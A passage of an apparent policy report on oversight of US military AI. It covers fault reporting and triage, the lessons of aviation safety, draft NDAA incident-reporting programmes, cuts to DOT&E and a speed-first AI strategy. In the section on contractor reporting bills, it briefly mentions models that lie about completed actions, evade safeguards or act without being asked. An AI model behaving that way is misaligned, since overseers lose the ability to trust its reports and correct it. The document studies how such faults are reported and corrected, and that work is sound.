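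All these designs need a supply of people, which a separate career track is meant to provide. The U.S. Army created 49B, a career field for AI officers, on 31 October 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that officers with a few years of service could apply in January 2026 and were due to transfer by 1 October, but that it was unclear how many the Army wanted. The Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* describes a phased start. Other routes are very small. The U.S. Marine Corps' *FY26-2 Artificial Intelligence Fellowship Selection Results* (2026) announced three successful applicants for a fellowship at the Naval Postgraduate School. With two intakes of that size a year, the fellowship would take 125 years to produce 750 people.

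A career track keeps people who would otherwise have to leave AI work to get promoted. It can't match salaries at AI companies, so ARI wants a special pay scale and scholarships in exchange for service. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone will look for faults. A new AI officer is likely to get more credit for building a tool than for showing that an existing one should be switched off, so some posts would have to be solely for checking AI systems.

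The brigade would do best with its own officer and deputy, a command that pools its samples, and a central cell that tests the models. If money is short, the officer's 24 hours should probably come first, because without them nobody sorts the reports or keeps the logs that the command and the central cell depend on. But the officer also needs the access that the Air Force lacked, because without information about the model, the brigade could count the model's errors every week and still not know what caused them.

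## Reporting faults and getting them corrected

Finally, the argument for a wider pool assumes that the faults staff report get corrected. *Patriot Missile Defense* (GAO, 1992) shows that in the 1991 Patriot failure the correction arrived too late. On 11 February the US Army received Israeli data showing that the radar's tracking had shifted noticeably after eight hours of continuous running. The Army released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users about very long running times, but did not say how long was too long. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Iraqi missile struck on 25 February, and the new software reached it the next day.

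Restarting the computer would have cleared the error in about a minute, but nobody had told the crew that eight hours without a restart was enough to cause trouble.

### Incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities

An incident is an event in which a system causes harm or operates outside its approved limits. A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but didn't, because of luck or because someone intervened. A vulnerability is a weakness that an enemy could exploit or that could lead to harm, even if nothing has happened yet.

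Suppose an update makes the brigade's image aid worse at finding missile launchers. The weakness exists as soon as the update is installed, and it is a vulnerability because an enemy who learned of it could hide launchers accordingly. There is a near miss if staff plan a convoy's route past a launcher the aid missed and an analyst spots the launcher an hour before departure, and an incident if the convoy leaves and the launcher destroys it.

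Near misses are worth reporting because they are usually more common than incidents and can expose the same fault before anyone dies. They are also easy to forget, since the convoy takes another road and everyone goes back to work. An analyst shouldn't have to decide which of the three terms applies. They can report that the aid missed a launcher, and someone with more time can classify it.

### From an odd result to a closed report

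The analyst's report needs to include the aid's log entry for the image and a note of what the analyst thinks the image actually shows. Software can attach the log entry, so filing the report might take the analyst only 30 seconds. If the analyst writes only "aid unreliable today", the report will be almost useless by the following week, when nobody remembers which image prompted it.

The next step is triage, which means sorting reports by urgency and deciding who should deal with each one. The brigade's AI officer first checks whether the aid was operating in its approved conditions and whether others have reported the same thing. A report of a missed launcher on a convoy's route needs a phone call straight away, even if the officer suspects the analyst is wrong.

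Reproducing a fault means making it happen again, which is often easy for an image model. The officer runs the same image through the same version, then through the previous one. If only the new version misses the launcher, the update is the likely cause. Trying other images might show that the aid misses launchers only when they are partly under trees.

Faults in language models and agents are harder to reproduce, because these systems can respond differently to the same request. If a model leaves a safety warning out of one summary in 20, a reviewer who repeats the request five times has a 77% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). The reviewer would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the omission. Reviewers who close reports as "could not reproduce" after five attempts will therefore dismiss many real faults.

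When one unit finds a fault, others using the same model need a warning before anyone knows the cause. Suppose ten headquarters use the model, the fault gives each of them 40 wrong labels a week, and a correction takes six weeks. They will receive 2,400 wrong labels in that time, but if a warning goes out after two days, only about 114 will reach analysts who don't know about the problem. The warning has to be specific enough to act on, such as "version 7 misses launchers under trees; search wooded areas by eye".

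The correction may be a new model, an older version, a fresh database record or a clearer display. Someone then has to test it, since a retrained model that finds launchers again may have become worse at finding lorries. A report should stay open until the corrected version is running in the units that had the fault. By that standard, the Patriot report was still open on 25 February, nine days after the programmers had finished their work.

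Before closing the report, the officer should add the launcher image to the acceptance test that later versions have to pass. The officer should also tell the analyst what happened, because people who hear nothing back after several reports are unlikely to send more.

### Seventy true reports and 495 false ones

Suppose a unit's users see 10,000 outputs in a week and 1% of them are wrong. Users flag 70% of the 100 wrong outputs and 5% of the 9,900 right ones. Reviewers receive 70 true reports and 495 false ones, so about one report in eight is true. Reviewing all 565 reports at 12 minutes each takes 113 hours, but the brigade's officer had planned ten hours a week for this work.

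Assuming that users flag 70% of wrong outputs is also optimistic, given how often doctors and radiologists missed planted errors. If users flagged only 10%, reviewers would receive ten true reports among the same 495 false ones.

A better form can reduce the false reports. It could include a field for evidence against the output, such as a newer photograph, and a list of known quirks, such as shadows that look like vehicles. Some users will give up halfway through, so the form will also lose some true reports. Alternatively, a colleague could check each flagged output before it goes to the officer. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that the form cuts the flagging rates from 70% to 65% for wrong outputs and from 5% to 2% for right ones, and that the colleague passes on 90% of true reports and 20% of false ones.

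| Arrangement | True reports | False reports | Share that are true | Officer's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70 | 495 | 12% | 113 |
| Better form | 65 | 198 | 25% | 53 |
| Second check | 63 | 99 | 39% | 32 |
| Both | 59 | 40 | 60% | 20 |

With both the better form and the second check by a colleague, the officer's work falls by more than four-fifths, but 11 true reports are lost. At two minutes a report, colleagues spend about 19 hours a week on checks without the better form and nine with it. A colleague who looks at the same screen may also make the same mistake as the first user, and then the second check will throw out more true reports than the table shows. Reports of possible danger to life should skip the second check.

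The officer could instead read a random tenth of the reports. If one recurring fault has produced 14 of them, the sample has about a 77% chance of containing at least one. A fault that only one person reported has a 10% chance. Sampling therefore usually catches a bad update that many people report, but usually misses a rare error, even a deadly one. Software that groups similar reports helps with both, because the officer can dismiss 200 complaints about the same shadow together and has time to read the unusual ones. The complaints may still be a reason to change the display.

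The share of false reports rises as the system improves. If only 0.1% of outputs are wrong, the same users will send seven true reports and about 500 false ones. Reviewers who find that 99 reports in 100 are mistaken will be tempted to stop reading carefully, when the faults that remain by then are the ones testing failed to find.

### What military aviation does

Armed forces have long experience of reporting problems with aircraft. After a serious US military accident, the service conducts a safety investigation whose only purpose is to prevent another one. Investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use their statements to punish anyone. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold such statements from companies that an injured pilot was suing over ejection equipment. A separate legal investigation collects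 its own evidence. A mechanic can therefore tell safety investigators about a skipped check without giving prosecutors a confession, although they may learn of it some other way.

The services also collect reports of hazards and near misses. The best-known scheme of this kind is civilian, and it grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

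The US aviation regulator responded by creating a national reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. Someone who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

There is good evidence that reports reveal hazards, but much weaker evidence about how far they reduce accidents. The US Navy and Marine Corps destroyed 776 aircraft in accidents in 1954 and 39 in 1996, and the rate per flying hour fell steeply too. But over the same decades the Navy introduced angled flight decks, standard procedures and better training for crews moving to new aircraft, and nobody tested the effect of changing only the reporting. The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety (2020) counted more than 6,000 accidents outside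 combat from 2013 to 2018, which killed 198 people, in services that had mature reporting systems.

The comparison between aviation and AI has other limits. A crash is obvious, while a wrong target ranking can look exactly like a right one, so an AI reporting system will miss a larger share of serious events. Pilots also have a strong personal reason to report a loose control cable, because it could kill them. An analyst whose AI tool labels a clinic as a barracks lacks that reason, because the mistake endangers the people in the clinic, who cannot file a report.

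Aircraft also change slowly. An inspection order for a cracked wing bolt is still useful a year later, but a supplier may replace an AI model twice before investigators understand a fault in it. However, every copy of a model has the same fault, while a bolt may crack on one aircraft years before it cracks on another. One good report about a model can therefore protect more users than one about a bolt.

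Confidentiality also needs limits, because US personnel must report possible violations of the law of war, and a confidential safety file cannot replace that report. After an AI-assisted strike on a school, for example, investigators would need both a protected account of how the staff used the software and a separate inquiry into who was responsible.

### The programme in the House defence bill

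Congress sets much of US defence policy in an annual law, the National Defense Authorization Act. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would require a single programme across the Department of Defense for reporting, tracking, analysing and correcting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It would cover systems in development and testing as well as those in use. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* (Regelbrugge, 2026), published by the law firm Wiley, describes the programme as the first of its kind but says many of its details are vague.

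The draft defines an incident broadly, to include unintended harm, operation outside approved safety, legal or mission limits, and a material loss of performance in real or realistic conditions. It also includes conduct that could foreseeably have caused significant harm, so near misses count. The launcher that the analyst spotted before the convoy left would qualify. A haystack labelled "truck" probably would not, although a sudden run of such labels might.

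One official would receive the reports and sort them by whether they need a response across the department, in one programme or locally. For department-wide and programme-level problems, the official would coordinate measures such as retesting or limits on use. A department-wide problem would also require a written plan for correcting it, and someone would have to confirm that any measures in it were in place before operational use continued. For local problems, the draft requires only that the official receive and categorise the report.

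Members of the armed forces, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could report in good faith through a protected process. The department could not punish them or take action against their contracts "on the basis of that report alone". The word "alone" leaves a gap, because a commander who resents a report can usually find another reason for a bad evaluation. The aviation rules are stronger in one respect, since they also limit how commanders may use the contents of a witness's statement.

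The draft calls for "prompt" reporting without giving a number of days. The programme must include a way to obtain logs, system data and model information in time to be useful, but the section does not say what happens if a supplier refuses. It also does not set a staffing level. If each of the 750 groups of 4,000 people sent the centre one report a week, and each report took 12 minutes to sort, the work would take 150 hours a week. That would require five full-time experts with 30 useful hours each. The Responsible AI Division had three people in February.

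From 2027 to 2031 the department would tell Congress each year how many reports it had received, how it had categorised them, what trends it saw and what it had done in response. Figures on how many faults it had corrected, and how long that took, would be more useful. A programme with 500 reports and 300 corrections would be doing more good than one with 5,000 reports and 40 corrections, even though the second might look busier.

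The committee approved its bill on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, MeriTalk reported. The bill still included the programme, as Section 1502, according to Bill Sponsor, a website that tracks legislation. It also included a request for a report on the civilian harm investigation into the Minab school strike. The House passed its bill on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December.

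The House released a version on the same day, and the two still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) keeps another of the May proposals, a directory of test sites, but that does not show whether it keeps the reporting programme. Neither version was yet law, so the programme's survival was unconfirmed and the department had no legal duty to run it.

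Congress enacted a narrower requirement in December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*. The provision orders the department to write a security framework for its AI, including procedures for reporting incidents, and to apply it to contractors through purchasing rules. The framework deals with theft, tampering and poisoned data, so a model that misses launchers under trees without having been attacked would fall outside its main purpose.

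### Seventy-two hours and seven days

The House programme relies largely on people noticing a problem and reporting it. Some faults appear first in a supplier's laboratory, where soldiers could not notice them. In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would require large AI contractors to tell the department about such faults.

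Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes a bill that would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions. They would have 72 hours after discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make the model work). They would have seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying conduct by a model. The defence secretary would have to issue the regulations within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

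The companies would also have to describe their security practices, say who has access to their models' weights and training, and disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. These requirements could help with the faults that ordinary users are least able to see, such as an agent lying about what it has done.

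The seven days start when the company discovers that the problem is material, so a company that is slow to decide gets more time. If on 1 March its researchers see a model lie about completed actions but do not conclude that this is material until 20 March, the report is due on 27 March. By then, the department may have used the model for almost four weeks without a warning.

Gillibrand's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), has the same two deadlines but a stricter starting point. The seven days would begin when the contractor discovers behaviour that official guidance lists or that a reasonable person would think likely to be material. If the contractor discovered the lying on 1 March and it met that test, the report would be due on 8 March. The bill's list of worrying behaviour includes deception, evasion of safeguards and unauthorised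 autonomous action.

The June bill also has no $100 million threshold. It would cover any company that supplies a frontier model under a defence contract, and the secretary would decide which models count. From 30 days after the bill became law, new contracts would have to include a reporting clause, and existing ones would need it within 90 days. The brigade's image aid would probably fall outside both bills, because its supplier is too small to meet the $100 million threshold and its model is too specialised to count as a frontier model.

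Each report under the June bill would describe what happened, which model it affected, the possible effect on missions and what the company had done about it. The department would have to pass the report to seven sets of recipients, including the contracting officer, the CDAO and Cyber Command, and notify two congressional committees within seven days. Units that use the model are not on the list of recipients unless the secretary adds them, so the committees could learn of a fault before those units do.

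Reporting rules like these also depend on companies looking for problems. A company that tests its models thoroughly will have more to report than one that hardly tests, so officials who hold a high number of reports against a company will discourage testing. The deadlines are still worth having, because the department cannot easily discover a theft of weights or a laboratory result on its own. Neither bill had become law by early December.

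### What suppliers keep to themselves

A company may refuse to disclose its training data, source code, weights or internal test results, sometimes for good reasons. Competitors could copy its methods, enemies could use a list of weaknesses, and logs may contain other customers' information. But a company also has a commercial reason to hide faults, and outsiders can seldom tell why it has refused.

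For most of the work of handling a report, the brigade needs only modest rights, much less than the whole model. The department can write these rights into the contract before it signs.

| What the brigade needs to do | Contract term | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the event | The right to export its own inputs, outputs and version records | Nobody can tell which version missed the launcher |
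| Find out whether an update caused the fault | Notice of every change, and access to the previous version for 90 days | The old model is gone before the comparison |
| Warn other units | Permission to share reports across the department and with allies | Ten headquarters discover the same fault separately |
| Get the cause investigated | A named engineer with the right clearance, and a deadline for a first answer | The report waits in a general support queue |
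| Get it corrected | Deadlines that depend on severity, with payment withheld for missing them | The supplier fixes it in the next release, or never |

Most units would gain little from a right to inspect the weights, since few have anyone who could learn much from them. But a central team investigating poisoned data or a concealed aim might need that access, perhaps on the supplier's premises. Stronger terms also cost money, and a supplier with many other customers may give up the contract rather than accept them. The department has more leverage before it signs than after 100,000 people depend on the product.

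How the department buys AI affects which records it can see. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) distinguishes buying a product, such as software, from buying a service in which the vendor supplies results continuously. With a service, the model and its logs may be stored on the vendor's computers, so the buyer depends on the contract even for records of its own use. GAO also found that companies sometimes offered a capability before the agency had written any specific AI requirement. An office that starts with the vendor's product and standard terms can easily forget to ask for logs.

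A June summary from the Senate Armed Services Committee describes a broader change that would require contractors to justify restrictions on technical data, a burden that now falls on the government. The change concerns military equipment in general, and a right to obtain repair manuals would not automatically include notice of a model update.

GAO studied 13 federal AI purchases in depth, four of them by the defence department, and examined 44 contracts and agreements. Officials said their difficulties included contract terms, rights over data and continuous evaluation. The White House budget office had told agencies to use an online repository to share what they learned, but defence officials were not ready to do so. The defence department agreed to GAO's recommendation that its policy require staff to collect lessons from AI purchases.

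The sample is too small to show how often defence contracts lack the right terms, but the harm from not collecting lessons is easy to see. If one command spends six months learning that it needs the previous version of a model to investigate a fault, the next command should be able to copy the clause requiring the supplier to keep that version in an afternoon. Otherwise, it will probably learn this only after its own first bad update, when the supplier has already deleted the old model.

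## Technical oversight: independence and the power to stop a system

Technical oversight means review of a system by people with the skill to judge it and the authority to have it changed or stopped. In the US defence department, those with the skill often work in different offices from those with the authority. Even a good fault report may change nothing if the only person who can restrict the system is also responsible for delivering it on time.

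### How oversight differs from control, management and advice

Laws and standards often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" for measures that act before or during a system's use to prevent a failure. A program that blocks any order for more than 500 tyres is a control, and so is a rule that an analyst must approve each target. Oversight reviews what has already happened, or works at the level of policy. It can uncover a failure, get the damage repaired or give managers a reason to take more care, but it can prevent a failure only through a control. For example, if testers discover that a decoy fools the brigade's image aid, somebody must still change the aid or restrict its use to protect anyone.

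The boundary between control and oversight depends partly on what counts as the system. In one of the paper's examples, an inspector checks goods at the end of an automated production line. The inspection is a control if the inspector counts as part of the line, and oversight otherwise. Manheim and Homewood accept either description, as long as the organisation states which it is using and what the inspector is there to catch. If the brigade's analysts count as part of the system, someone else has to assess how well they check it.

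Technical oversight differs from management, which is the programme office's job, and from advice, such as GAO's recommendations, which managers may turn down. It is also narrower than oversight as Manheim and Homewood define it, because they include accident reviews by people who cannot stop a system.

To oversee an AI system, a body must be able to see it, judge it, and stop it. A body that can do all three can later fail without anyone deciding to weaken it. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car that depends for its safety on a passenger who can take the wheel, but is later used to carry children alone. A military equivalent would be an image-analysis tool that reviewers approved because an analyst checks every box it draws, but that somebody later connects directly to a planning agent.

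### DOT&E's powers in law

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun did badly in tests. The Senate approved it 91 to 5, according to an August 2026 letter to the defence secretary from Senator Warren and other members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

On paper, Title 10 of the U.S. Code gives the office's director access to all department records and data the director considers necessary, and the right to send observers to any operational test. The director and staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons and of the under secretary for research and engineering. The director can take a concern to the secretary without anyone's approval. The president can dismiss the director but must tell both houses of Congress why.

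Whether the office can judge what it sees depends on its people. The law requires "sufficient professional staff" but does not give a number.

Its power to stop a system is the weakest of the three. The office approves the operational test plans of major programmes, so it can hold up a programme whose test would be too easy. But the section of the code that sets out the director's duties gives no power to take a fielded system out of service. The director has to persuade the secretary or Congress to do that.

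The law was also written with hardware in mind. It defines operational testing as the field test of "weapons, equipment, or munitions", which suits a missile better than a platform that recommends targets. However, the director may designate other programmes as major under the law, and could use this power to bring AI software under the office's review.

### The May 2025 order

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), the memo containing the order, allowed only one member of the senior civilian grade. It placed the office's existing leaders on leave and ended contractor support within seven days. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to the deputy secretary's review. Carroll Quade,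 previously the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, took over the director's duties.

Accounts of the office's earlier size vary because they count different things. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 94 staff at the time, including military personnel. A GAO table of authorised civilian posts adds up to 89, possibly because it omits units that the office later abolished.

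| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Cyber assessment has nearly recovered, while the land unit has about a quarter of its earlier posts. Congress has since barred the department from eliminating certain cyber test teams without sending it a certification, under section 1507 of the 2026 defence act (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). AI testing did less well, as one of two directorates that the office abolished had handled emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field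 weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

### Duplication, delay and what the office lost

The department argued that much of the office's work duplicated other people's or went beyond what the law required. MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* quotes the department's aim of removing "redundancy in the defense acquisition system". The armed services have their own testers, so DOT&E does spend some of its time reviewing their work, and each question it asks takes up a programme's time. GAO agreed in June 2026 that the changes had streamlined some processes.

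The memo put the savings at more than $300 million a year. Cutting 96 civilian posts would save that much only if each post cost over $3 million a year, so most of the savings must come from elsewhere, such as contractors' work.

A second review is useful if it finds faults the first one missed. Suppose a service's testers miss 20 of every 100 serious faults. If DOT&E also misses 20%, independently of the service's testers, only four faults get past both. If DOT&E relies entirely on the service's summaries and assumptions, all 20 do. The value of the second review therefore depends heavily on whether the reviewers can examine the raw data themselves.

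The evidence on whether testing causes delay is old. In 2015, according to ExecutiveGov, Michael Gilmore, then the director, said that several studies, including one by GAO, had found that testing did not cause delays or cost overruns. Gilmore was defending his own office's work, and the studies concerned programmes that take years. The complaint about delay is more serious for AI than it was for most of the weapons in those studies. A two-month review hardly matters to a ship that takes a decade to build, but it is a long time for an AI model that the supplier will replace next month.

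GAO found that the reorganisation had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Action officers, who assess individual programmes, told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know. Military Times gives electronic warfare as an example. Staff also could not always get access to information, although the law still entitled the director to see all of it. When the support contract stopped, the office's access to test data was disrupted for about two months because a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, managed the database. The office also lost secure rooms that its staff needed for classified work.

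The oversight list had shrunk from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight, so the staff cuts do not account for the whole drop. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two before the order (265 programmes, 126 posts) to nearly four now (173 programmes, 45 posts). These figures leave out the contractors who used to help.

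The rank of the office's staff also affects its influence with the services, because a general can put off an action officer more easily than a deputy director. The deputy directors used to have roughly the standing of a two-star general in those dealings. Action officers with no supervisory rank now do the deputies' work on top of their own, although the director told GAO of plans to make the deputy jobs senior posts.

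A growing share of programmes may avoid DOT&E altogether. In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110 efforts on the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route. Action officers worried that the services could choose this route to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require. The department directed overseers to do what the law requires, and the law does not explicitly put these programmes under DOT&E. GAO has asked Congress to consider whether the law should.

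GAO found a risk but, as Military Times points out, did not identify a faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts. That is only mildly reassuring, because an office with fewer reviewers will also find fewer faults.

Outsiders now have less information because the office has removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). In its letter, the Office of Senator Warren argues that Congress always intended the public to have these reports, but the law itself requires an unclassified version for Congress and does not mention a website. The department also missed a deadline to report to Congress on how the reorganisation had affected testing, and had still not done so in May 2026.

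### One chain of command for promoting and checking AI

The CDAO both promotes AI and writes the guidance on using it responsibly, so its head has to choose between the two when a deadline conflicts with a review. The side with most of the staff and money will usually win, and the Responsible AI Division was unlikely to do so in February 2026, when most of its posts were vacant. Keeping both jobs in one office does have an advantage, because people who field AI systems know how they fail, and an office without that experience may write impractical guidance.

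A single chain of command promotes, runs, reviews and authorises Maven Smart System. The CDAO's programme office both manages and oversees it, and the under secretary for research and engineering, who authorises it, has been the CDAO's superior since August 2025. This chain has access to Maven and the power to stop it, and its engineers may well be the best people to judge it. But everyone in the chain has a job that depends on the platform's success. By contrast, the law makes DOT&E independent of the under secretary.

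The under secretary would not necessarily ignore a serious fault, and an official who controls the whole chain can act faster than a committee. The danger is greater in doubtful cases, such as a drop in accuracy from 90% to 85%, where a reasonable person could decide either way and every incentive favours keeping the system in use.

### The assessment team in section 1533

Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), requires a team to develop a single method of assessing AI models for the whole department. The team must write standards for performance, documentation, testing and security, decide how demanding assessments should be for uses with different risks, and set up a process for approving uses of AI.

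| Deadline | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The secretary sets up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | The secretary names organisations to lead on particular kinds of AI use |
| 1 June 2027 | The team finishes the assessment framework |
| 1 January 2028 | The department finishes assessing its major AI systems |
| 31 December 2030 | The team closes, and another part of the department takes over |

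It is not publicly clear whether the department met the first deadline. The law requires a briefing to congressional committees within 30 days of each of the first four steps, but it does not require a public announcement. The other deadlines have not yet arrived.

The CDAO heads the team, whose stated purpose includes both evaluating models and enabling their "rapid development or procurement". Its members include the services' chief buyers and information officers but not DOT&E, although the secretary may add it. The law does not specify what happens to a system that fails the team's assessment. The team may learn to examine and judge AI systems well, but its power to stop one will depend on rules it has yet to write.

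Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, criticise the long timetable because companies release new frontier models many times a year. They accept that Congress was right not to fix performance thresholds in law, because these would soon be out of date, but think it should have explained terms such as "governance structures". They also object to the definition of a major AI system, which covers only systems with at least 500 users a year. The number of users is a poor guide to how much harm a fault could do. A targeting aid used by 40 people in one headquarters would be exempt from the compulsory assessment, while a widely used travel-booking program might not be.

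Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, thinks the department may apply the section less cautiously than Congress wrote it, because the department has also created a Barrier Removal Board to remove whatever slows AI down.

### Testing provisions in the 2027 bill

Two sections of the next defence bill relate to these problems. In the text the U.S. House of Representatives released on 8 December 2026, section 212 deals with DOT&E's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. Section 218 would revise an alternative testing route that Congress created a year earlier to make testing of new software programmes more agile, as Kraus describes.

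Deputies with senior rank would strengthen DOT&E, but a lighter route for software could reduce what it gets to review. A quicker route need not mean weaker testing, though. For AI, a series of short tests after each update would be better than one long test of a version that will soon be replaced.

The House passed its version of the bill by only 216 votes to 212, and a Senate vote on taking up the committee's version failed 50 to 46, according to POGO (2026), a group that campaigns for government accountability. Myers (2026) was still writing about a draft on 9 December in *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law*, so neither provision was yet in force.

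### Britain's military aviation regulator

The Military Aviation Authority, which Britain set up in 2010 after the Nimrod inquiry, comes closer to passing the third test. It writes the safety rules for military flying and audits the units and companies that must follow them. It can suspend or withdraw a company's approval to design or maintain military aircraft, which stops the work without anyone having to persuade a minister first.

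The British overseer's responsibility also lasts for as long as an aircraft is in service, while DOT&E concentrates on testing before a weapon is widely used. An overseer with the British remit would be more useful for a system that changes every month, because most versions troops use will arrive after the main test.

The authority is part of the Defence Safety Authority, which works inside the ministry under a charter from the defence secretary. DOT&E's independence has a firmer basis, in an act of Congress, but a US defence secretary was still able to remove most of the office's staff with a two-page memo. For an overseer's independence to mean much, its budget and posts need protection as well as its legal status. In December 2025 Congress tried to protect DOT&E's budget by requiring the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. According to the letter from Senator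 Warren's office, GAO's audit shows that the department is not meeting this requirement.

The British example has limits. The authority regulates aircraft, so a decision aid in a headquarters is outside its main work. It is also easier for a regulator to require a safety case than to make the people writing it think, and many safety cases remained poor after the authority was set up.

### Does independence make oversight better?

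The case for an independent overseer starts from the premise that people whose careers depend on delivering a system have reasons to interpret doubtful evidence in its favour, or not to look for it. Manheim and Homewood similarly argue that companies may avoid searching hard for their own failures. The premise is well supported, for example by the Nimrod's safety case. But it does not apply equally to everyone close to a system, since a pilot who has to fly the aircraft has a stronger interest in finding its faults than any official does.

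Independent reviewers may not share these incentives, but they have a bias of their own. If they approve a system and it kills someone, they can expect an inquiry. If they delay a good system and soldiers die for lack of it, probably nobody will trace the deaths to the review. An independent office may therefore be too cautious. That risk is a reason to publish its decisions and measure the harm its delays cause, but not a good reason to hand the decision back to the people selling the system.

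Independence also helps only if the outsider can find what insiders have missed. The argument for it is weakest here, because distant reviewers may not understand the mission. Suppose a reviewer in Washington sees that the brigade's aid is finding 80% of vehicles, well under the 90% in its assurance case, and switches it off. The brigade's analysts know that in this forest they find only 65% without it, so the reviewer has made the convoys less safe by enforcing the standard. Action officers who oversee programmes in unfamiliar fields and reviewers who cannot see the data are likely to make more mistakes of this kind.

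The objection is strong against reviewers who work alone, but much weaker if local staff detect the problems and an independent office decides what to do about the serious ones. GAO's 13 recommendations on weapons testing would also give users more say, but the department had not carried out any of them by August 2026, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office.

For the brigade's aid, which several other brigades also use, the powers might look like this. The arrangement and its time limits are invented.

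| Who | What they may do | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Disregard an output and report it | That output |
| Brigade's AI officer | Suspend the aid in the brigade, or restore the previous version | 72 hours |
| Independent office | Extend the suspension to every unit with that version, or lift it | Until a corrected version passes its tests |
| Commander | Keep using the aid in an emergency, and send the office a written reason | One operation |

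The programme office can argue for lifting a suspension but cannot lift one itself. The AI officer needs only modest evidence to suspend the aid, since a mistaken suspension leaves one brigade without it for three days. The independent office should ask for more evidence before suspending the aid in ten brigades, since a mistaken three-day suspension would lose 30 brigade-days of use. It could have the other nine brigades check 79 images each and ask how well their analysts do without the aid. That would give it the mission knowledge it lacks.

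This arrangement could also fail if commanders declared an emergency every week, or if AI officers hesitated to suspend a system their own commander likes. The independent office would need to count the emergencies, and somebody outside the brigade would need a say in the AI officer's promotion. The office would also need enough staff to answer within 72 hours. If it usually took two weeks, suspensions would expire before it reviewed them, and units would go back to using the aid by default.

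## Whether speed should come before assurance

An office that can suspend a system for weeks will sometimes leave soldiers without a tool they need. The leaders of the US Department of War think delay is now the greater danger. Their AI strategy, which Defense Secretary Hegseth issued as a memo in January 2026, puts speed ahead of most kinds of checking (Department of War, 2026).

### The January 2026 strategy

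Hegseth describes military AI as "a race for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins". The CDAO must arrange with suppliers for new models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and buyers must make this a primary criterion when choosing models. The memo lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with rules on data sharing, network approval, contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in a statute. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

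In the memo, Hegseth also tells staff to accept that the risks of slowness "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", without defining alignment. The word may refer to a model's goals, but Pentagon staff often use it to mean agreement between offices. If Hegseth meant agreement, he is only telling people not to wait until everyone agrees. Either way, the memo lists testing as a blocker.

The strategy does have a plan for finding faults. Operators are to try new systems in continuous field experiments, give feedback "within days not years", and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. The CDAO must measure how quickly projects field their systems, how much people use them and how they affect missions, and project funding will depend largely on these measures. The memo does not require anyone to count the faults users find or measure how long they take to correct.

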